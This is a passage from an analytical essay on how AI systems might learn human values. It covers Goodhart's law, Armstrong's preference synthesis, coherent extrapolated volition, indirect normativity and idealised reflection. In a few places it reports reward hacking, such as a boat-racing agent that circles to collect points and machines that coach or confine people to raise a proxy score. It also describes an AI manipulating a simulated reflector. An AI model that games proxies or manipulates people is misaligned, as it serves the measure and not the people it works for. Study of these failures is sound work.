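On either reading, giving a powerful machine the proxy data as its goal would be dangerous. Under Goodhart's law, when people optimize hard for a measure, it stops tracking what they wanted it to track. Steiner gives the example of a 100-question test whose scores correlate well with how much students know. If schools do whatever raises the scores, they end up teaching only the 100 answers.

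The discovery reading gives a simple account of this. Let G be the true value of a plan and M its score on the proxy, so that

M = G + noise

Suppose that G and the noise are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same spread. A plan that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, because on average half of a high score is luck. A plan that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5, so the shortfall grows as the machine searches harder for high scores. This is the mildest kind of failure, since the winning plan is still better than most. The failure is worse if the proxy and the truth agree only in ordinary circumstances, or if the machine can influence the proxy directly. A machine that scored itself by whether the smoker said she was content might coach her to say so, and one that counted smoke-free evenings might lock her in.

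If G exists, the solution is to estimate it better. A machine that knew how noisy its scores were could halve them all, and would then not overestimate the top-scoring plan. More generally, it could assign probabilities to several value hypotheses and choose the plan with the best expected value. Armstrong notes that researchers disagree about whether this removes the problem. This approach also requires a prior over preferences and a rule for updating it, and behaviour alone cannot supply either.

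On the construction reading there is no G, and so no gap between M and G. But some results are still obviously failures. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for the game's score, and it learned to circle endlessly, collecting the same three bonuses while the boat crashed into things and caught fire. Steiner can explain this failure without True Values. If asked, the programmers would have said they wanted the boat to win the race, and they were wrong about what rewarding the score would do. Steiner writes in *Goodhart*, the last post of the series, that most of the standard examples are like this, and that assuming True Values works well for them.

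Other failures also look different once we stop assuming that people have True Values. A machine may find a plan that people have no settled judgement about, so that similar people disagree and trivial influences change their answers. Or it may find a plan where several reasonable ways of interpreting a person disagree, even though they agree about everything familiar. For example, the smoker's purchases, her words and her friends' opinions all imply that she doesn't want her flat to burn down, but they don't agree on whether she would want a pill that removes her wish to quit. Strong optimisation tends to find such plans because it searches far outside ordinary life. Collecting more data about ordinary evenings would not help much, since the interpretations already agree about those.

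The remedies therefore change too. A machine could stay near familiar ground by using a quantiliser, which picks at random from, say, the best 1% of ordinary plans instead of searching for the best one. Steiner thinks this avoids the freakish plans but is too weak for problems people find hard. The machine could also consult the smoker's meta-preferences about how others interpret her. It might then reject a plan because of how somebody arrived at it, even if nobody could find fault with the plan itself. One of Steiner's commenters observed that Goodhart's law is most impressive when True Values exist, because it then shows that proxies fail even in the best case. If we give up True Values, proxies are no less likely to fail, but their failure is harder to define.

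### Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences

Armstrong has described in some detail what F might be. Under his plan, discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the machine does most of the inference and people supply the right assumptions.

The starting point is the partial preference, a comparison a person makes in a mental model between situations that differ in one respect. Examples are "I wish I were rich rather than poor" and the smoker's thought that it would be better not to wheeze. Each has a weight for how strongly the person feels it. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong called such a model, together with its label of better or worse, a proto-preference. Counting these labels as the components of the person's preference is a normative assumption, as he says. This assumption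 gets around the impossibility theorem in the same way as inspecting Alice's reasoning at the poker table, because the labels belong to the mental process behind the policy.

At any moment a person has very few of these comparisons in mind, so the machine has to ask for more. But a question can create the preference it asks about, and a long conversation can create an extreme one. Armstrong therefore admits only one-step hypotheticals, which are short questions that leave the person more or less unchanged. "Would it be better if your coat never smelled of smoke?" qualifies, but a two-hour case for hedonism does not, even if the smoker says she wants to believe whatever convinces her. Armstrong deliberately excludes most of what people mean by reflection, because he thinks that if someone reflects for a very long time, her preferences may drift, or change at random until they happen to settle.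 His procedure uses the preferences she has at one time and leaves the machine to reconcile them.

The machine groups similar partial preferences and uses each group to rank all possible worlds in the one respect that group concerns. A fear of being mugged might become a general aversion to violence and theft. The machine gives less weight to judgements about bizarre situations, because the concepts those judgements rely on may no longer make sense there. It also needs to replace some concepts with what people associate with them, so a liking for "natural" products becomes a liking for what is healthy, traditional and non-polluting. It then puts the rankings on a common scale and takes their weighted sum.

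Meta-preferences change the weights of other preferences. Suppose the smoker's wish for a cigarette after work has a weight of 6, her wish to be healthy 3, and her wish to set her son a good example 2. Smoking wins by 6 to 5. But she also has a meta-preference that cravings should not run her life. If this reduces the weight of the craving by a third, to 4, not smoking wins. If it reduces the weight by a tenth, to 5.4, smoking still wins. The size of the reduction determines which preference is inferred, but Armstrong gives no formula for how far a meta-preference of a given strength should move a weight. He hopes that such details matter little, provided that every version avoids disaster.

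A meta-preference may refer only to preferences at lower levels. Otherwise "simple preferences should count for more", which is itself simple, would increase its own weight. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes sorting partial preferences by level and combining them from the top down, using each level to revise the method for the next. A higher-level preference does not automatically override a lower one. For example, a vague desire for consistency need not override a strong love for a particular person.

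The output is a utility function, which Armstrong chooses because he expects it to be more stable than other kinds of preference in an agent that can modify itself. It corrects factual mistakes but not flaws of character. If a man wants to date someone only because he wrongly believes that it would make him happy and respected, his utility function includes happiness and respect but not the date. A bigot's utility function will be bigoted unless he has meta-preferences against bigotry.

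Armstrong argues that even a poor approximation of the synthesis would rule out the worst outcomes, such as a machine abolishing all human contact because contact is sometimes painful. Everybody can see that this goes against most people's preferences, so a very intelligent machine could see it too. The argument is persuasive for outcomes that people would recognise as terrible. But it assumes that the machine already has a sound definition of the synthesis and is trying to approximate it, as Armstrong accepted when a commenter questioned him.

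Wei Dai, who has written extensively on whether machines could do philosophy, objected in the comments to Armstrong's suggestion that standard machine learning should be able to extend partial preferences to full ones. Dai said that he values the existence of positive conscious experiences but has no idea how to extend this value to all possible worlds, because he cannot tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind having such an experience. People try to answer such questions by doing philosophy, and Dai thought that understanding what they are doing might make it possible to program or teach a machine to do it.

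Armstrong replied that the problem belonged to an earlier part of his plan, which deals with connecting the symbols in someone's head to things in the world. He conceded the main point, that machine learning could not yet solve it. His method for connecting symbols to things relies on features that occur together in normal human experience, such as faces, voices and signs of pain, but in Dai's cases they no longer occur together. Armstrong later worked on this kind of problem under the name of concept extrapolation, which AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) explains as extending a concept sensibly to different situations. One example is a picture of a new combination of sausage and bread, which may or may not contain a hot dog. A mistake about consciousness would be more serious, and nobody can tell whether something is conscious by looking at it.

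A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* raised a more basic worry, that proto-preferences are no easier to identify than preferences. When the smoker imagines how her son feels about the smell, her brain contains a model of him, including his labels of better and worse. The machine needs a rule for telling his labels from hers. Armstrong answered that neuroscientists know some things about mental models, but he admitted that reading the models off a brain was still close to science fiction. He thought the definition was useful anyway, because it indicates when to trust ordinary methods. What people say is good evidence only when they have no reason to lie about the comparison in their heads.

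He also left open how the synthesis should count a person's refusal to accept its result. People tend to reject values that others impose on them, so someone is likely to answer "no" when a machine tells them "this is what you really prefer". That refusal is itself a preference about the synthesis.

### A theorem about refining one's values

Armstrong restricts reflection because he distrusts where it might lead, but there is also a mathematical case for doing more of it. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information about the world never lowers the expected utility of someone who then chooses rationally. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a similar theorem about clarifying one's own values.

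London and Mohseni use the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, in which acts, events and outcomes are all propositions, and each proposition has both a probability and a utility. The utility of an act is the expected utility of the ways it could turn out. This makes it easy to split an act into more specific ones, which they call refinement. The smoker can split "quit" into "quit with patches" and "quit without help", and ask how she feels about each.

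The theorem needs two main assumptions. The refinement reflection principle requires that her present utility for an act equal the utility she expects to give it after thinking it through:

U₀(A) = E[U₁(A)]

She may be sure that her opinion will change, as long as she doesn't expect it to go up or down on average. Refinement uncertainty requires that she not know how the finer acts will compare, and that their possible utilities vary continuously, so that an exact tie has probability zero. London and Mohseni also assume at first that thinking costs nothing and that the decision to think is not itself evidence about anything. Let V₀ be the utility of her best act before refinement and V₁ the utility of her best act afterwards. If she refines an act that is currently her best, then

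E[V₁] > V₀

Suppose she gives quitting a utility of 50 and carrying on smoking 40. She thinks that, after reflection, her utility for each of the two ways of quitting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, independently of the other. If she quits without reflecting, she is equally likely to do it either way, so her expected utility is 50. If she reflects first, she can choose the better way, or carry on smoking if both come out below 40, which raises her expected utility to about 68.8.

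If each round of reflection takes the same effort and the expected gains shrink towards zero, she should continue while the next gain outweighs the effort. With expected gains of 8, 4, 2 and 1, and effort equivalent to a loss of 3 per round, she would stop after two rounds. Refinement can also help someone who doesn't know how to trade one value off against another. If the smoker cannot weigh her enjoyment of the evening break against her health, she may find a version of the break that is both more enjoyable and healthier, so that she doesn't have to weigh them.

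London and Mohseni extend the argument to conflicts between people. An arborist and a baker find a rare orange, and each assumes that whatever one gains the other loses. When they think about why they want it, they find that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can get what they value most. For zero-sum games with two players and two acts each, London and Mohseni prove that when one player refines an act, both can expect to gain at the equilibrium with the highest total welfare. The result assumes that the refinements change the two players' payoffs independently, which fails in games like chess, where the rules keep every new option zero-sum.

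The smoker's gain of 18.8 in the theorem for one person is measured in the utilities she will have after reflection, so it may not be a real benefit. Suppose that the two ways of quitting are really worth 50 each, and that reflection only adds random errors to her opinion of them. The reflection principle still holds, because the errors average out, and she still expects whichever way she ends up preferring to score 68.8. But the extra 18.8 comes entirely from the errors, as with the high-scoring plans in M = G + noise. On the discovery reading, the theorem shows a real benefit only if her later judgements are well-founded estimates. On the construction reading, there is no prior fact for those judgements to get wrong, but it is less clear why she should accept her later utilities as the standard.

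London and Mohseni model someone who makes her existing commitments more precise, which they distinguish from transformative experiences that change a person's values. If the smoker expects that a month among heavy smokers would lower her utility for quitting from 50 to 30, she violates the reflection principle and the theorem does not apply. The theorem also does not imply that two different sequences of refinements would lead her to the same choice. She can expect each sequence to be worthwhile and still choose patches after one and cigarettes after the other.

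### An experiment with short reflective dialogues

Psychologists have argued for decades that people construct their preferences on the spot when they face unfamiliar choices. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a system built around this idea. The system uses the language model GPT-3.5 to help people work out what they think and then to judge new cases on their behalf.

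In their first study, 21 participants watched a blue agent gather apples on a small grid and decided whether it was behaving respectfully. The grid was divided into four orchards, each belonging to a different agent. Each participant commented on a few varied examples. The system then guessed which features the participant was relying on, suggested others, and asked why these did or didn't matter. Participants who changed their minds could revise their comments once. Finally, the system asked about the example it was least sure of. The language model then labelled new examples as respectful or disrespectful, using the whole conversation as its instructions. The second study followed the same procedure with nine participants and a self-driving car that had to choose whom to endanger.

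After the conversation, participants labelled 50 cases, and Blair and colleagues used 20 of these to test the predictions. The comparison system had examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue. Scores in the first study are balanced accuracy, which weights respectful and disrespectful cases equally, so guessing scores 50%.

| Method | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
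| With reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Without reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Individual neural network, 30 labelled cases | 59% | 79% |

The advantage of the dialogue is fairly secure in the first study, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 13 percentage points. The interval is wider in the second, at 4 to 27 points, as expected with only nine participants. The neural network did clearly better than the dialogue on the car, but it had 30 labelled cases from each participant, while the dialogues used four examples in the first study and six in the second. So the dialogue is a good way to learn something from a few examples, but not always the best way to predict someone's judgements.

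Participants also disagreed with one another about respect. They used 12 different features between them, and only one pair used the same set. A network trained on everyone's labels together scored 48%, no better than guessing.

The experiment is a modest test of reflection. The dialogues lasted about 16 minutes on average in the first study and 18 in the second. Only seven of the 21 participants in the first study and one of the nine in the second went back to revise their comments. Nobody had to reconcile respect with other things they cared about, or say which of their reactions they would rather not have. The smoker would have to do both to settle whether she wants to smoke, and that could take her years.

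The interviews are more informative than the scores. Several participants said their idea of respect had changed during the conversation, some of them in response to the system's suggestions. This complicates the comparison because participants labelled the cases afterwards. If a suggestion persuaded someone that collecting garbage before apples was respectful, she would probably label later cases accordingly, and a system with access to the conversation could predict those labels more easily. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the system's influence on participants rather than from a better understanding of what they thought before.

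The participants may have been discovering what they meant by respect, or making it up with the system's help. We cannot tell which from Blair and colleagues' study, because each person had only one conversation. A further study could vary the features the system suggests. If people reached much the same definition regardless, that would be evidence of discovery. If they adopted whatever the system mentioned first, it would be hard to argue that they had held the definition all along.

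## Specifying what a person would want

The participants in Blair and colleagues' study reflected for about fifteen minutes. The smoker might need ten years, and nobody can give her the conclusions before she has done the thinking. Anyone who wants to be guided by long reflection therefore has to ask what she would want if she had thought it all through. The answer is her preference on reflection, defined as what she would want at the end of a specified process of reflection.

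Until somebody specifies the process, the question has no answer. There are five blanks to fill in:

1. The starting person. She could be the smoker at the shop counter, short of nicotine, or the smoker at breakfast with a cough.
2. The information she gets. This could be the statistics on lung disease, a month of conversations with people who have it, or every fact there is.
3. The changes the process may make to her. It could correct her arithmetic, calm her down, make her cleverer or take away her craving.
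4. The stopping point. She could think for an afternoon, for a thousand years, or until her opinion stops changing.
5. The way of reading the verdict. We could ask what she now wants for herself, or what she would advise the woman at the counter to do.

The result can depend on whether we ask what the idealized person wants for herself or what she would advise her actual self to do. The utilities from the beginning were 100 for living contentedly without cigarettes, 60 for smoking as she does now, and 0 for quitting in misery and then starting again. Suppose we start with the smoker at breakfast, tell her the medical facts, remove her craving and let her think for a week, and none of this changes the three numbers. If we then ask what she wants for herself, she wants no cigarettes, because without a craving she can live contentedly without them, and 100 is more than 60. But if we ask what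 she would advise the actual smoker to do, she has to consider that the actual smoker still has the craving and only a one in ten chance of quitting. An attempt is then worth 10 and smoking is worth 60, so she advises her to carry on smoking. Her advice would change only if the chance of success rose above six in ten.

Both ways of specifying what the smoker would want are reasonable. One relies on her judgement at its best, and the other avoids prescribing a life that suits somebody who doesn't exist.

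### Ideal advisers

Philosophers worked on this problem long before AI researchers did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues group the recent proposals with the ideal observer theories that Roderick Firth and Richard Brandt discussed in the 1950s. Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. On his theory, an act is right if such an observer would approve of it. Because the observer is not any particular person, the theory is better suited to questions about what is right than to questions about what is good for the smoker.

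Ideal-adviser theories replace the observer with an improved version of the person herself. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that someone's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully and vividly informed about herself and her circumstances and made no errors in reasoning. He defined it by the improved self's advice because, as the smoker's case illustrates, that self may have no use for things the actual person needs. Brandt had proposed a different test in 1979, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. Under this test, a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. A craving for cigarettes could pass if it persisted after repeated reminders of emphysema, whereas a process that simply removed cravings would not test whether they could survive such exposure.

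### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for machines is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). It begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would satisfy his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

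Extrapolating a volition means working out what someone would want under better conditions, which Yudkowsky describes in four clauses. The first is that we "knew more", as Fred would if he looked in the boxes. The second is that we "thought faster", which Yudkowsky takes to include thinking better as well as thinking for longer. For example, someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, and a week later see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.

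The clause about being "more the people we wished we were" goes further. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, and explains that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. A machine that could inspect Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and that the explanation is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The machine works out that he would be horrified by his plan if he had less hatred. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Facts and extra thinking time might not remove the smoker's craving, but this clause presumably would, if her wish to be free of it is as firm as Fred's wish to be free of hatred.

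The final condition is that we "had grown up farther together". People change their minds around others, so a model of someone deciding everything alone would be wrong about what she would want.

The rest of the definition concerns what to do with the results, which Yudkowsky wanted to combine across all of humanity. He names three ways an extrapolation can go badly. Spread means it could come out in several different ways. Muddle means it contradicts itself, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now, and ranges from results she would readily agree with to ones she would find incomprehensible. Muddled wishes count for less, so a strong and clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%.

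Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to require much more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose our distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot follow. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky decided that some of them did not belong in the starting procedure because they might make it too hard to replace. He left both the rules and the retraction in the document. He calls the starting procedure an initial dynamic because its purpose is to find out what procedure people would want in its place, so the programmers need only a satisfactory first version. He accepts that they have to start somewhere, and that different satisfactory starts might lead to different final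 versions, each of which would select itself as the one people want.

Yudkowsky does not recommend that people treat each other this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept his decision, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. If humanity's volition is too chaotic for a machine to extrapolate, the machine should ask a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. These precautions are sensible, but they leave extrapolation itself undefined. Yudkowsky describes it as "something complicated" that takes in a brain state and produces a volition.

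### Indirect normativity

The reference entry *Indirect normativity* (2022) uses that term for specifying an AI system's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions, instead of writing them down. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a specification mathematically precise. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes the construction as combining a mathematical model of a single human brain with a description of an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI system's utility function U is then defined as whatever utility function the brain comes up with.

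U can be well defined even if nobody runs the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares it to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, which exists even though nobody will ever count them. A sufficiently capable machine might estimate U without running the simulation and act on the estimate. The comparison gives less reason to think this estimation is feasible, because mathematicians can estimate the number of primes in one line using a theorem about how primes thin out, and there is no such theorem about centuries of human thought.

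This proposal specifies what Yudkowsky left open, but it gives great weight to one person and one environment, and the environment won't be neutral. A commenter in a later discussion of idealised reflection pointed out that the world is on pause during such a procedure, with no poor people to help and no factory farms to close, so devoting oneself to a moral cause would feel less like a mission and more like finally writing a novel. Someone who forms her values there may care more about protecting a future utopia and less about present injustices. The smoker's case raises a smaller version of this problem. After three centuries with nowhere to buy cigarettes, her model would probably have lost interest in them, but we could not tell whether it had learned something or merely got out of the habit.

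*Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, raises a more technical worry. The simulated person has plenty of time and might use some of it to predict what the AI system will do. If her predictions affect the definition she writes, the system has an incentive to behave in whatever way leads her to write one that is easy to maximise. It doesn't need to send her a signal, because her prediction of its behaviour is enough. One participant replied that the system gains no control over her deliberation if she ignores it. That seems right, but it means she must spend centuries thinking about the future without thinking carefully about the AI system, which is the most powerful thing in that future.

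Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, the construction was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. *Indirect decision theory* leaves open the possibility that people could also delegate the theory of rational choice to an AI system.

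The three specifications compare as follows.

| | Railton's adviser | Coherent extrapolated volition | Indirect normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting person | The person herself | Everyone now alive | A model of one person's brain |
| Information | Everything relevant about herself and her circumstances | Whatever people would learn | Whatever the environment supplies |
| Permitted changes | Removal of errors in reasoning | Better thinking, growth in company, loss of disowned desires | Whatever centuries of thought bring about |
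| Stopping point | When her information is complete | Not fixed | After centuries |
| Reading of the verdict | What she would want her actual self to want | Strong agreement between people | The utility function the model produces |

### The argument from idealised attitudes

A machine's designer might adopt one of these specifications simply as a sensible way to make decisions. Some philosophers make a stronger claim, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls idealising subjectivism: something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after a suitable process of idealisation. Carlsmith has leaned towards this view himself, and he has also set out some of its main difficulties. The argument for it, applied to the smoker, goes roughly like this:

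1. Nothing is worth wanting independently of what anybody wants or cares about.
2. So what matters to the smoker depends on her own attitudes, which also explains how it can move her to act.
3. She can be mistaken about what matters to her, so it is not simply whatever she wants now.
4. She is mistaken when her present attitudes differ from those she would have under better conditions.
5. Some procedure determines what counts as better conditions for her.
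6. Therefore what matters to her is what she would value after that procedure.

Moral realists reject the opening premise. They may agree that a perfectly informed smoker would value the right things, but they think she would be recognising the value of those things rather than creating it, just as someone who correctly judges that it is noon does not make it noon. The words "and because" in the definition mark this disagreement, since subjectivists hold that the idealised attitudes create the value. Subjectivists therefore have to accept some strange results, such as that eating bricks would be good for someone if that were his settled and coherent wish after every improvement.

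It is much harder to deny that people can be mistaken about what matters to them. Carlsmith describes Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is a simple robot with no feelings. He also describes Harriet, who wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't. In both cases, it seems wrong to say that what they want now settles what matters to them.

But the two mistakes, if both are mistakes, are of different kinds. Alfred only needs to learn a fact, and what he wants for conscious puppies can stay the same. Harriet already has all the facts, so correcting her means siding with one of her desires against another, and the smoker's case is like hers. Carlsmith lists eight cases that might attract someone to the view, and only Alfred's is simply a factual error about how to get what one wants. He suspects that much of the view's appeal comes from cases like Alfred's,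 but that it is mostly needed for cases like Harriet's.

### Choosing among idealisations

The most vulnerable premise is that some procedure counts as better conditions. It would be easy to defend for an imaginary robot with "maximise paperclips" written in a slot in its program, because we could make the robot cleverer and better informed, then check the slot to make sure its values hadn't changed. But we could also read the robot's values from the slot, so we wouldn't need the idealisation. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot. On this view, the smoker's values are whatever the procedure produces, so we can't require the procedure to make her wiser without changing her values. We also can't test the procedure for accuracy, because there is no independent truth for it to match.

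An account of what a person would want on reflection must distinguish good procedures for changing her values from bad ones, such as a blow to the head. Full information is the obvious test, since it seems to favour nobody's opinions and leaves her nothing further to learn before deciding, but a being that knew everything would hardly resemble her. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its favourite world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, carrying out a computation that no human concept describes. It can explain the appeal only by saying that the result is kind of like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith is drawn instead to a world of happy puppies, and the galaxy-sized version tells him that choosing it would be a terrible mistake. It is unclear why he should defer to this being merely because it developed from him.

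Information can also change people in ways they would now resist. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic, but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to her would call this brainwashing, though after reading it she would say that it had opened her eyes. A procedure that gives her full information presumably includes the novel. If Hume was right that facts about the world don't determine what to want for its own sake, adding more facts will not settle the choice between the smoker's health and her evening pleasure. Designers can add vivid imagination, empathy or a calm mood to the procedure, but each addition involves a judgement about what makes somebody a good judge. *Full-Stack Alignment*, a 2025 paper discussed below, makes a similar complaint about theories of corrected preference.

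We could leave these judgements to the person, as Yudkowsky does when he says that the volition should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". But the smoker may have no single wish about this. At breakfast she wants her calm self to decide, and in the evening she thinks her calm self has forgotten what a hard day is like. Even if she consistently preferred the calm self, Carlsmith sees no obvious reason why a desire about desires should overrule an ordinary one, since both are desires. Leaving the judgement to her would also make her present view of the best procedure the one opinion she could never be wrong about, yet people revise such opinions when they see the results. Someone who trusts a method of moral reasoning, and then discovers that it would make her stop caring about her son, may reasonably conclude that the method is flawed.

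The rule that she should use the procedure she would choose if she were wiser leads to a regress. Suppose we pick procedure P₁ because a wiser version of her would choose it. "Wiser" must mean improved by some procedure P₂, and we need a reason to trust P₂. If the reason is that she would choose P₂ after going through P₃, we need a reason to trust P₃. If we stop at some step without a reason, a different stopping place might have given a different answer. If we never stop, there is no verdict. The only other possibility is a loop. In the simplest loop, we trust a procedure because people who have been through it approve of it.

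Loops of self-approval are too easy to construct. If a tobacco company ran a course that convinced people that smoking is the best thing in life, its graduates would approve of the course because they would think it had taught them what matters. A clinic that gave people a lasting horror of cigarettes would have equally grateful patients. Self-approval is therefore compatible with opposite values, and it has little to do with what the smoker cared about beforehand.

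Making the procedure more elaborate does not get rid of the problem either. If ten copies of her thought for a thousand years, and another ten spent a thousand years checking each step, one could still ask for a hundred copies, a billion years and another layer of checking, in case the last layer made a mistake.

The regress is a bigger problem for idealising subjectivism than for Yudkowsky's plan. Carlsmith says his complaint is not about finding a process that one could run in practice, or one that is more trustworthy than one's present self. A team of programmers could start with a procedure they consider adequate and use it to find a better one. But a theory of what matters to the smoker needs the correct procedure, and an adequate starting point gives the correct answer only if all adequate starting points lead to the same answer.

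### Convergence, tolerance and choice

Some defenders hope that all sensible procedures lead to the same answer. If they all gave the smoker the same verdict, nobody would need to choose between them, and the regress would be harmless. This is possible, and Carlsmith treats it as a hope, but it is a prediction about how people would change under conditions that nobody has observed.

A related argument is that it is rational to bet that the procedures will agree. If they do, someone who ignores them misses the answer. If they don't, no answer is better than any other, so she loses nothing by deferring to one of them. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replied that this is true only of people whose values are still undecided. Someone already deeply committed to helping others can lose that commitment by deferring to a procedure whose result is partly arbitrary, and by her present standards this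 is a loss. She could protect herself by using only cautious procedures, which fill in the gaps in her views without changing her convictions.

An account of what a person would want can also allow for some disagreement among improved versions of her, just as some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs make the difference. Hardly any plausible improved version wants to spend her life eating bricks or torturing cats, so those would be mistakes for her even if the versions disagree about everything else. One defender of coherent extrapolated volition imagines a thousand simulated copies of Christiano living together comfortably and discussing what to do with the universe until a large majority agrees on a plan. He accepts that small changes to this arrangement might produce very different futures, and says he would be content with one drawn at random. Another defender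 suggests modest improvement, such as a person twice as clever who thinks for ten times as long. He expects the direction of change to be fairly stable at that scale, even if unlimited reflection never reaches a stable answer.

These replies are convincing about catastrophes. Yudkowsky's rule that forbidding should need less agreement than commanding fits such cases well, and so does Armstrong's hope that even a rough synthesis of preferences would exclude the worst outcomes. The replies don't help much with the smoker, though. Her plausible improved selves all agree that her flat shouldn't burn down, but they may disagree about the cigarettes, which is what she wanted to know.

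Carlsmith responds by giving up the idea that an idealised self has authority. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might resemble the villain Voldemort. Carlsmith thinks the friend is free to reject both that self and the process that produced it. What the friend would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it. Carlsmith compares this with existentialism, because on this account people partly create their values by choosing and cannot replace that choice with a calculation about hypothetical selves.

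He illustrates this with a ghostly copy of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time, talk to anyone, make more copies, and eventually found a civilisation devoted to working out what it values. He would be strongly inclined to follow the ghost's early advice, but he would trust the ghosts less as they became harder to understand. Eventually, deciding whether they were still right would be more like making up his mind than discovering something. He treats them, and other hypothetical selves, as advisers he can consult and overrule.

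This view avoids the regress by denying that there is a correct procedure to find. It also removes the fixed target that a machine was supposed to compute. A machine could still tell the smoker what various versions of herself would say and why, which might be very useful, but it would have to leave the decision to her. Carlsmith concedes that he can't fully explain how a choice that creates a value differs from an arbitrary pick, though he insists that it does. Someone choosing between the puppies and the mirrors hopes not to make a terrible mistake, and people don't feel that way about choosing between two identical bales of hay.

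### Alternatives to values on reflection

If preference on reflection is so hard to specify, a machine might do better to serve the simplest alternative, present intent, which is what a person is trying to get done now. A commenter who defends this approach says that he wants to keep the money in his bank account. A clever argument might eventually convince him to give it all away, but he doesn't want a machine to act on that possibility today. He wants it to act on the preferences he has now, even though they may be inconsistent and he may not endorse them all.

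Serving a person's present intent does not require a galaxy-sized adviser or a thousand years of thought, and it lets the smoker quickly veto anything done in her name. But it still requires some interpretation. Fred asked for box A intending to get the diamond, so a helper that serves his present intent has to decide which of his mistakes to correct. The smoker's intent changes between breakfast and evening, so if she sets up an assistant in the morning to help her stop, someone has to specify whether an order at the counter cancels the arrangement.

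Defenders of extrapolation point out that people's present preferences include some about how their preferences should change. In their view, a machine that applies those to the rest has begun to extrapolate. The commenter with the bank account admits to having such preferences but says that overall they do not dominate his others. Steiner makes the more practical objection that a machine making clever long-term plans for someone has to interpret what she wants in situations she has never considered, and that designers who try to avoid choosing an interpretation will choose one without examining it. Intent therefore works best for tasks with a clear and fairly near end.

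Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow the standards appropriate to their social role. They accept informed preferences as a partial solution, since a person who wants a diamond and learns that it is in the other box really does want that box. They doubt that this solution handles changes that involve no learning. Someone may drift into new tastes, adapt to an oppressive environment, or deliberately take up a different way of life. Her later preferences are neither better informed nor more rational than the earlier ones, so a theory of informed preference gives no reason to favour either. Averaging over her past, present and future selves would require choosing weights for them, and it would treat her as a series of moments instead of one person with a life to lead.

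They argue that much current practice already follows role standards without calling them that. When companies train a language model on human feedback, the people who rate its answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy receiving it. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it is unsure what a user values. When two options are hard to compare, it helps the user make an informed choice and doesn't pretend to know which is better. It lets the user's values grow without manipulating them, and it refuses to help the user harm other people.

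This theory suits the smoker because a good human assistant would tell her the odds, find nicotine patches and remind her of her reasons for quitting, all without knowing whether she would be a smoker after a thousand years of reflection. But whoever describes the assistant's role has to make the difficult judgements. They must decide which kinds of change the assistant should support. The assistant must also sometimes put her values ahead of her immediate requests, so it needs a way to tell which it is hearing when she asks for cigarettes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect society to settle such standards by negotiation and agreement. That gives the standards a legitimacy that one programmer's choices would lack, but the agreement may depend on who takes part and how long they talk.

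Another proposal, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), tries to say more about what a value is, using "thick models of value". Philosophers call a word such as "courageous" thick because it both describes and evaluates, while "good" is thin. An ordinary preference ranking is thin in a similar way, because it records that the smoker prefers one outcome to another, but not why. The ranking looks the same whether she smokes from pleasure, habit, addiction or pressure from friends. Economists can try to exclude distorted preferences, but they then have to decide what full information is and which circumstances distort a choice. Edelman and colleagues object that a theory of preference doesn't answer those questions, so the answers must come from somewhere else.

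They describe four ways of giving values more structure:

- A model can restrict what a value may be about. If values are criteria that are part of living well, then acquiring wealth isn't one, since people want wealth for the sake of other things.
- It can require a connection with actual practice, for instance that people accept the value as a justification for what they do.
- It can test whether a value remains useful from several points of view. Honesty is useful to many people in many situations, while a passing fashion isn't.
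- It can require each new value to improve on an old one. Somebody torn between honesty and tact may come to see both as parts of respect for the person she is talking to, and this also tells her when each should come first.

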